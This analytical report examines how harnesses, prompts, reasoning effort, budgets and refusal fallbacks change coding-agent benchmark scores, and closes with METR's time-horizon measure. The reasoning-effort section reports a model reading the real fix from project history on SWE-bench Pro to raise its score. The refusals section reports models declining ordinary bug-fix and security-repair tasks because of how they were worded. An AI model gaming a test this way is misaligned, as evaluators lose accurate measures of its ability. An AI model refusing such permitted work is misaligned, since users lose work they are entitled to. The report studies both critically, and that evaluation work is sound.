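In a *fixed-harness comparison*, every model runs in the same harness, as on DeepSWE. Apart from chance, differences in score then come from the models, but they may not hold in other harnesses. In a *native-harness comparison*, each model runs in its own developer's harness. This is closer to what customers buy, but it can't show whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness.

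A crossed design runs several models in each of several harnesses. Researchers can then estimate the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, and the *interaction*, which is the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing. Two models from Liu and Han's experiment show why the interaction matters. These are their pass rates on the 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with DeepSeek's averaged over two runs:

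| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek's lead | 2.5 points | 13.5 points |

A tester who ran both models in mini-SWE-agent would have reported a small lead for DeepSeek, while one who ran both in OpenCode would have reported a lead 11 points larger. That difference is the interaction between model and harness, and it comes mostly from Qwen's poor results in OpenCode, which doesn't continue cut-off responses.

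Crossed designs require many runs, since each added harness means running every model again. Researchers also need to repeat each pairing to distinguish an interaction between model and harness from random variation between runs.

### The case for a large effect

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the fullest argument that the harness matters more than the model. On a long task, an agent has to notice failed commands, keep the important facts in its context, and undo its mistakes. The paper treats all three as functions of the harness, since the model can respond only to the text it receives. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one that the harness doesn't show it.

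The paper also collects cases in which the same model scored very differently in two harnesses. The largest differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models under common conditions. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the project's own generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in a standard harness (45.9%), while six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of one another.

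These cases show that a poorly suited harness can severely lower a good model's score. They are weaker evidence about the choice between good harnesses, because SWE-agent was built for repairing code and the generalist harness was built for many kinds of task. The harnesses also came from different teams with different budgets and aims, so the cases don't isolate the cause of the gaps.

The paper therefore adds a controlled experiment. Three models, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, each attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses:

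- The minimal harness kept the full history and had no retries after failed tool calls, no checks on the work and no means of recovery.
- The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools with simpler descriptions, and retried failed calls.
- The full harness added a self-check at every step, detection of loops and contradictions, and a way to return to an earlier state.

The table gives the average pass rates. The ranges are in percentage points, and the variances are in squared percentage points.

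| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 | 12.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 | 13.72 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | | |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's mean is 58.17%, and its three scores are 5.67 points below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it, so its variance across harnesses is

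(5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²) / 3 = 29.56.

The variance in scores across harnesses, calculated for each of the three models, averages 18.48. The variance across models, calculated for each harness, averages 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the paper's headline ratio of 7.8.

Squaring the distances makes the contrast look larger than it is in points. On average, changing the harness moved a score by 10 points, about three times the 3.5 points from changing the model.

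The agents' logs suggest why the better harnesses helped. In the minimal harness, an agent often found a plausible fix but then used up its 50 steps, lost track of what it had learned, or broke something that had worked. In the improved harness, agents sometimes thought they had made progress when an edit had failed or a test command had run no tests, and the full harness caught both problems.

### How far the experiment reaches

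The experiment could hardly have found a large difference between models, because the researchers chose three with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice suits the paper's thesis, which covers only models of comparable ability, but it means the ratio of 7.8 doesn't apply to models in general.

The harnesses, by contrast, ranged from almost bare to fully equipped. Few developers choosing between finished products would consider one like the barest. Leaving that one out lowers the ratio to about 3.3, so the harness still matters more than the model, but by much less.

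In six of the paper's nine comparisons, two models changed places when the harness changed. But three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200. The other three all come from GLM-5.1's jump to 65.5% in the full harness. The main evidence that rankings depend on the harness is therefore that the full harness suited GLM-5.1 unusually well.

With only 100 tasks, chance could easily account for a 2.5-point gap between models, but it could hardly account for GLM-5.1's 13-point rise. Chance probably didn't create the high ratio either, because it adds to both variances, which tends to lower the ratio between them. The repeat runs are surprisingly consistent, differing by at most one task in all nine pairings. The run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues and Liu and Han found on SWE-bench Verified implies a typical difference of two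 to four tasks. Someone should repeat the experiment before others rely on its exact figures.

### The case for a small effect

Companies put a lot of work into their own harnesses. In February 2026, METR tested whether these get the most out of the companies' models, measuring ability by time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and carries out the best.

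METR resampled its data many times and counted how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so METR found no sign that the companies' harnesses were better.

Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage, because people normally use them interactively and METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. METR also used the general GPT-5 model rather than the specialised GPT-5-Codex, which might have suited Codex better. METR's early results for other pairings of model and harness suggest that the better harness depends on the model. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe.

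Arjmandi made a similar comparison on 80 private tasks, with two attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% interval for the Opus difference runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, so the experiment rules out only large average effects.

The near-tie for Opus combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from real code projects but 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, the overall difference between two harnesses depends on the mix of tasks, as the difference between two models does.

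*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) found that the same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. There were only 50 tasks, so each was worth two points, and only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance.

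The same experiment found a far larger difference in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, which the paper lists among the likely causes. Goose's total works out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn with either model, which is very little for a program that has to send the model its instructions and history every turn.

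Such errors are easy to make. An earlier version of Arjmandi's paper counted some reused input twice, which made deepagents look 2.6 times as expensive per solved task as Anthropic's harness. The corrected figure is 1.3 to 1.6. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token records and found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. Harnesses can clearly change the cost of a task a lot, but a factor of 40 is doubtful.

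### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

Liu and Han's experiment is the most informative of these because they could check whether changing the harness altered the results more than rerunning the same agent did. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access, and repeated at least one run for each model with nothing changed.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the verdict no more often than rerunning the same agent did. Each changed it on 13% of the tasks at the median, while changing the model changed it on 26%. Agents also tended to edit the same files whichever harness they ran in. Each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model.

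Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the larger set of 445 tasks. For eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses, the 90% interval excluded a gap of more than 5 points. Claude Code is an elaborate commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is deliberately plain, but their scores differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

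One of Liu and Han's results shows that a single run can wrongly suggest an effect of the harness. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the first run differed by at most 0.2 points between harnesses. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

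Some pairings of harness and model did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was the best harness on the 45 hardest tasks, solving 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. So a developer can't tell which harness is best for one model by testing harnesses with another model.

The choice of harness made little difference for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the experiment. It solved 36 or 37 of the hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, it scored 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% respectively. Scores this high leave little room for a better harness to improve them, so the result may not carry over to harder benchmarks.

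### Splitting ability into model, harness and pair

The experiments so far each cover only a few pairings of model and harness. Public leaderboards include many more, but most models on them appear in only one or two harnesses. Researchers have tried to separate the model's contribution to a score from the harness's using *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that exam designers use to place test-takers and questions on a common scale.

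Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*. The probability that the agent solves the task is

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit (called a logit) higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two logits higher, 88%. On this scale, the same improvement in ability adds fewer percentage points near the top. Half a logit raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%.

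Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the harness:

*θ* = model ability + harness ability.

This assumes that a good harness adds the same number of logits to every model. The assumption was tested by hiding the results of some agents whose model and harness each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicting which tasks those agents would solve. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.9% for a version fitted to all the data, including the hidden results.

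Those figures suggest that simple addition works well, but they are a weak test for interactions between model and harness. Predictions based only on how often other agents had solved each task would have scored 85.2%, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues also warn that simple addition may stop working as companies train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

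Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a third part for the particular pairing:

*θ* = model ability + harness ability + pair effect.

If abilities simply add up, the pair effects should all be close to zero. Bulut fitted this version to 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, then calculated how much each part contributed to the variance in ability.

| Data | Model | Harness | Pair |
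|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% for harnesses in the first row is unreliable. Of the 111 models in those data, 93 appear in only one harness. When a model and a harness appear only with each other, the data can't separate their effects on the score, and the statistical method divides the variance between them largely by assumption. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on runs whose model appears in at least two harnesses and whose harness appears with at least two models. In these crossed runs, the model accounts for 81% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified and 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

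The SWE-bench figure is imprecise because it rests on ten models and ten harnesses. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the harness. The Terminal-Bench intervals, based on all 143 runs, are narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the harness.

On both benchmarks, Bulut rejected the idea that model and harness abilities simply add up. This agrees with the interactions that Liu and colleagues found in the SWE-bench Verified results. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in EPAM's harness, but GPT-4o solved only 26% in that harness and 38% to 39% in two others. The pair effect also includes run-to-run luck and differences between versions of the same harness, so the true interaction is probably smaller than the table shows.

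Adding the two abilities together still gives useful predictions. The average error was 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified for pairings absent from the method's data, and 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for runs whose model and harness both appeared elsewhere. That is accurate enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to rank the leading agents, whose scores often differ by less.

Bulut's data come from teams that chose their own models and harnesses. If the teams with the best harnesses also tended to pick the best models, the estimated effect of one could include some of the effect of the other. The controlled experiments avoid this problem, but they include far fewer models.

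### Why the results differ

The harness's share of the variance in scores depends on how much the compared models differ, as well as on how much the harness matters. On all the Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs, Bulut estimated variances of 2.40 for models, 0.22 for harnesses and 0.10 for model-harness pairs, so the model's share was 88%. If the harnesses stayed the same but the models were nearly equal in ability, with a variance of 0.04, the model's share would fall to 11% and the harness's would rise to 61%, even though every harness helped as much as before.

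Claw-SWE-Bench shows the same thing in a controlled experiment. Zheng and colleagues ran three models in each of seven harnesses, and repeated all 350 tasks three times for each pairing. They kept the task prompt, time limit and grading the same, and removed later versions of each project's code so that agents couldn't copy the fix from them.

| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
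|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 81.7% | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenClaw | 79.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| nanobot | 79.6% | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 76.5% | 69.1% | 56.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 76.1% | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| Meta-Harness | 74.9% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

Changing the harness moved DeepSeek's and GLM's scores by 10.2 points each and Qwen's by 24.3, shifts about as large as those in the three-by-three experiment, or larger. The models still finished in the same order in all seven harnesses, because the gap between first and last place was 18 to 33 points.

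Applying the earlier variance calculation to this table gives an average variance of about 29 across harnesses and 102 across models. The model's variance is about 3.5 times the harness's, whereas in the three-by-three experiment the harness's was 7.8 times the model's. Meta-Harness had an unfair advantage because Zheng and colleagues tuned it on the same tasks, but leaving it out only lowers the ratio to 3.3. The number of points a harness can add or remove is roughly the same in both experiments. Its relative importance differs mainly because the three-by-three experiment compared models of nearly equal ability, while the models in this table are further apart.

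Other comparisons covering a broad range of models also found that scores vary more between models than between harnesses. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between harnesses.

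The harness matters most when two models are close. By a rough calculation from Bulut's Terminal-Bench estimates, if two equally able models ran in two randomly chosen harnesses, the harness effects and model-harness pair effects would typically separate them by about 0.8 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance on a task into 69%. If both ran in the same harness, only the pair effects would remain, typically about 0.45 logits, or 50% against 61%. Using the same harness therefore removes much of the distortion, but that harness can still favour one of the models.

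These estimates may be too high for the leading companies' own harnesses, because public leaderboards also include many experimental ones. Liu and Han's results for finished products were mostly within 5 points of each other. But nearly all the crossed experiments used bug-fixing tasks, many of which take an engineer less than an hour. The harness may matter more on day-long projects, where an agent's history can outgrow its context window many times.

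A gap of a few points between the leading models of late 2026 is weak evidence that one is better if they ran in different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is well within the range that a change of harness can produce. The deficits of 18 points or more that Cognition reported in November for Meta's and xAI's models are harder to explain by harness, because the largest difference for any one model among the finished products Liu and Han tested was 14 points, and that was on only 45 tasks.

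## How much do prompts, effort and budgets change the comparison?

A tester who runs every model in the same harness still has to decide what instructions to give, how much reasoning effort to allow, when to stop the models, and how to score tasks that a model refuses. These choices can differ even between models in the same table. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode.

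### An instruction to write mergeable code

The request for clean, mergeable code would hardly affect the grade on a benchmark that only runs hidden tests. On FrontierCode, though, a model that fixes a bug but also tidies a neighbouring file can lose all its marks for the task, so a one-line warning against unrelated clean-up could raise its score a lot.

OpenAI defends the message by saying that it resembles part of the instructions Astra gets in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and that "the prompt was not optimized for the eval". The first point is a good one, because the score may then reflect the performance that Codex customers get. The second means only that OpenAI didn't tune the wording to raise the score, and an untuned instruction can still raise it.

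The benefit may be small, since Lu and colleagues explain that every FrontierCode task already includes the project's own guidelines on testing and style. But OpenAI published no score without the message, and even a small benefit would matter in Astra's near-tie with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on the Main set. Part of Astra's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could also come from the message.

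A fair test would run every model with and without the same message, which would also show how much each one gains from it. Alternatively, each model could get the instructions its developer supplies to customers, although that would compare products more than models. The same problem arises outside OpenAI. LLM Reference reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score on its CursorBench test to improvements in the prompt and harness.

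### Does careful prompting raise scores?

Extra instructions often change how an agent works without making it solve more tasks. Many projects now include a file of guidance for agents, usually called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested such files with several models and agents. It found that the agents followed the instructions, but the files generally didn't raise success rates and increased costs by more than 20% on average.

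Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found something similar in *Agents on Rails*, using 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. With extra documentation, GPT-5.6 Luna used the framework's built-in functions more often, but its success rate barely changed. Both results suggest that OpenAI's message would matter more on FrontierCode than on most benchmarks, because FrontierCode gives marks for following conventions.

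Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested 18 versions of the user's instructions on 24 coding tasks. Six open-weight models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens when asked to give several approaches and choose the best. Across the comparison runs, they succeeded 95.2% of the time with this instruction and 96.5% without it. The tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement, and an exploratory gain on the harder ones disappeared when Weinberger and Hozez checked it on separate runs. On a task with an ambiguous description, an agent told to stop early failed in three of five runs because it didn't read a file containing the requirements, while there were no failures without that instruction.

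A prompt can help a lot when it makes an agent do something useful that it would otherwise neglect. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on 500 tasks, many of which require information from outside the project. A prompt encouraging web searches raised the average score from 48.5% to 56.7%. Scores rose from 41.7% to 61.1% on repairs to scientific software, but by only 0.1 points on building a project from a written specification. The average gain is larger than most gaps between leading models, so giving the prompt to only one model could easily change a ranking.

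It isn't clear whether weaker models gain more from careful prompting. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) describes research in which models that answer without a separate reasoning phase gained substantially from structured prompts, while reasoning models often did as well or better with plain instructions. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) notes that larger models may be more sensitive to their instructions than smaller ones.

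In the closest controlled test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the harness as well as the prompts, and used general assistant tasks instead of coding. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the set-up, but the results didn't support this. With runs affected by a software fault excluded, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 points between harnesses, more than either weaker Claude model's score did. So there is no good basis for adjusting a model's score for its prompt without testing that model.

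### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort has settings such as low, medium, high and max. A higher setting usually makes a model think for longer at each step, and an agent also tends to take more steps and check its work more often. But "high" does not mean the same thing for every model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers build these settings, such as training a model to respond to an effort word in its instructions or cutting off its reasoning at a limit.

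The setting can change which model comes first. Sun and colleagues reanalysed DeepSWE's published runs at each setting and calculated how often at least one of two attempts at a task would succeed:

| Model | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 70.6% |

Luna trails Claude Sonnet 5 by 41 points at low effort but leads it by six at extra-high effort. Between the same settings, its deficit to Sol shrinks from 57 points to nine. A comparison at only one of these settings would give a very misleading picture of Luna.

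But more effort doesn't always help. In Sun and colleagues' own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.58). Kimi K3 fell from 72 tasks at high effort to 65 at max.

A higher score at higher effort can also come from cheating. The original SWE-bench Pro environment contains each project's later history, including the real fix. On a sample of 44 tasks, Sol read the fix in 15.9% of cases at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. In this small sample, there is no evidence that the extra effort made Sol better at solving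 the tasks itself.

### Best setting, default setting or all of them

OpenAI and Cognition report each model's best score at any effort setting. This shows what a model can do with a well-chosen setting, but chance can also raise the reported score. Suppose a model would score 50% in the long run at each of five settings, and single runs at those settings give 47%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 53%. The reported score would be 53%, three points above the model's long-run score.

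If luck typically moves a single run's score by 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of five equally good settings will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.7 points too high, so a model with more settings has a small advantage. Averaging five runs at each setting, as Cognition does, would reduce the 2.3 points to about 1. The bias is also smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others, because luck then rarely decides which one comes first.

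LLM Reference's *frontiercode main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort as the top scorer on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, with 54.6%. More thinking may have led to patches that the graders scored lower, or the medium-effort runs may have been the luckiest. A reader raised this problem in a Hacker News discussion started by streamer45, and someone who had worked on FrontierCode's data replied that internal charts showed no meaningful effect on the ranking. Testers could avoid favoring lucky runs by choosing the setting from one batch of runs and reporting the score from another.

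Kryukov and Petrov instead ran every model at its provider's default effort setting, which is high for Claude Opus 5, medium for GPT-5.6 Luna and max for Kimi K3. The results show what customers get if they don't change the setting, but partly reflect how each company balances quality against cost. At their defaults, Opus 5 solved 92% of runs and Luna 73%. Luna rose to about 86% at high effort and 89% at extra-high. Its 63 runs at extra-high cost $2.34 in total, compared with about $120 for Opus 5's runs at its default.

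CursorBench, which uses multi-file tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor, shows how much the choice of policy can matter. On version 4.0, Cursor reports these results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Comparison | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort (high and medium) | 44.7% | 31.1% | 13.6 points |
| Maximum effort | 46.6% | 41.7% | 4.9 points |
| Similar cost ($4.87 and $4.40 per task) | 40.7% | 37.7% | 3.0 points |

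Opus 5 leads in all three comparisons, but most of its lead at the default settings comes from the settings. FrontierSWE runs every model at maximum effort. Cursor and Artificial Analysis list each setting separately, which is more useful to a buyer because it shows how much additional effort costs and how much it helps.

### Limits on time, turns and money

A budget can be a hard limit that ends the run, or the amount a customer is willing to spend. Hard limits affect some models more than others. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on recent browser vulnerabilities, which agents had to exploit within 300 turns. Sol scored 5.5%, but it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, so OpenAI calls the lower score an artefact of the turn limit.

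Testers also differ in how they treat unfinished work. Dan and colleagues give each agent 50 minutes on the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks and, like Arjmandi, grade whatever patch exists at the deadline. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit. SWE-bench Pro's original rules also fail a correct patch if the run cost more than $5, so a price cut alone could raise a model's score.

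When a test has a time limit, a model's score depends partly on how fast its provider's computers run it. In their Terminal-Bench experiment, Sun and colleagues gave Kimi K3 five times the standard time and DeepSeek V4 Flash nine times, to account for the speed of the service hosting them. With the standard limit, both models might have scored lower for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code.

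For spending, Cursor publishes the score and average cost per task at every effort setting. These are some of the results for CursorBench 4.1, from early December 2026:

| Effort | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.8% ($0.08) | 23.9% ($0.28) | 42.7% ($1.43) | 53.4% ($4.26) |
| Medium | 34.2% ($0.17) | 46.4% ($1.28) | 50.0% ($2.85) | 54.2% ($5.01) |
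| High | 37.5% ($0.31) | 57.3% ($4.57) | 54.5% ($3.87) | 56.5% ($10.51) |
| Extra high | 45.2% ($0.56) | 61.4% ($8.09) | 56.7% ($6.54) | 58.8% ($17.84) |
| Max | 48.4% ($1.14) | – | 58.1% ($11.88) | 61.3% ($48.11) |

Whether Haiku or Hydrogen scores higher depends on the budget per task. At about 30 cents, Haiku leads by nearly 14 points. At a little over a dollar, it still leads by two points but has reached its maximum effort. Hydrogen's score keeps rising with more spending and ends 13 points higher, which makes it the better choice at $8 per task.

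The ranking of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also depends on the budget. Opus is slightly ahead up to about $12 per task, and Fable leads from about $18. Their scores differ by only one or two points around where the lead changes, and Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance. Neither model would be the obvious choice at those prices, because Gemini 4 Neon scored 57.7% for $3.07 and 65.4% for $10.67.

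The dollar figures are averages over all tasks, so a hard spending limit on each task could produce different curves. The curves also move when a company changes its prices.

### Refusals and fallback models

When a model refuses a task that looks dangerous, the provider may pass the task to another model, called a fallback. If the fallback succeeds, testers have to decide which model gets the credit.

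Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two scores for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it ran with two older Claude models as fallbacks and used them in 23 of 267 attempts. The score is 85.0% if those attempts count normally and 79.0% if they all count as failures. The difference is 16 attempts, so 16 of the 23 attempts with a fallback passed. Leaving out all 23 gives a score of 86.5%.

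With fallbacks switched on, a customer gets a service that scores 85.0%, while Fable scores 79.0% without help. The six-point gap doesn't measure a difference in programming ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The 86.5% score covers only the tasks that Fable accepted, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 gives a more direct estimate of how much safeguards lower scores, because the two Anthropic models have the same weights but Fable has stricter safeguards. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3% in Anthropic's tests, with Fable refusing 20.9% of attempts and passing them to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's figures for the same two models are 0.9 points apart. The safeguards therefore seem to lower scores on this benchmark by between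 one and four points, though chance could account for a gap of that size.

Refusals matter far more for security work. On SRE Bench, fallbacks helped Fable 5.1 in 195 of 262 attempts, and its score falls from 22.9% to 10.7% if those attempts count as failures. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt finished by a fallback like any other, but gives a zero to any attempt that ends in a refusal. Testers who treat fallbacks differently could therefore publish very different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

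Refusals can change a model's rank even on an ordinary programming benchmark. In the Rails benchmark, Claude Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs, one fewer than Claude Opus 5, after refusing all three attempts at a task worded like a security test report. Kryukov and Petrov estimate that it would otherwise have scored about 95% and taken first place. In a later round, they found that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to repair a security flaw because of how the bug report was worded. A team that rarely handles security reports could reasonably ignore such refusals, but one that handles them often should test its own wording before choosing a model.

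## Which single measure should stand for software-development ability?

Comparing models across several benchmarks, harnesses and effort settings produces dozens of scores, and a single measure would be easier to use. The main candidates are time horizon (the length of job an agent can finish), a composite index, a rating based on users' votes, and the cost per solved task. They don't always rank the same model first. Time horizon comes closest to describing what an agent can do, but cost per solved task is usually more useful to a buyer choosing between two models that can both do the work.

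### Why averaging benchmark scores doesn't work

Ranking models by their average score across several tests, the obvious single measure, can give different results depending on how the scores are scaled. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 is well ahead of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench but slightly behind it on DeepSWE and FrontierCode Main. The plain average of the three puts Fable 5.1 ahead, 58.0 to 56.0. If each test is first rescaled so that the lowest of the six models in the table gets 0 and the highest gets 100, Fable 5 leads, 68 to 56.

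Both calculations are done correctly. In the plain average, the benchmark with the widest spread of scores has the most influence, and that spread depends on which tasks its makers kept. Rescaling removes this effect but gives DeepSWE's 6.7-point range, much of which could be chance, the same weight as Terminal-Bench's 38.8-point range.

Subtracting scores has a similar problem, since Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 more than doubled when Cognition revised FrontierCode. The gap depends on the tasks as well as the two models, so a ten-point gap on one set of tasks has no fixed equivalent on another.

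### Time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human work instead of points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Working out how to convert a data file from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours.

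To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher estimates the length.

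Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which means that going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

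*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of four hours, but agent A has a *β* of 1 and agent B has a *β* of 0.5. Agent A's 80% horizon is then one hour and agent B's is 15 minutes.

| Task length | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
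| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Agent A is better for someone who hands out one-hour jobs and needs most of them to work, while Agent B is better for someone who can accept discarding two of every three attempts at a sixteen-hour job. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show this difference, which also occurs between real models. Kwa and colleagues measured 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR measured about twelve hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

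Two horizons are easiest to compare as a ratio. With a *β* of 1, an agent whose horizon is twice as long as another's succeeds 67% of the time on tasks that the other completes half the time. An agent whose horizon is four times as long succeeds 80% of the time.

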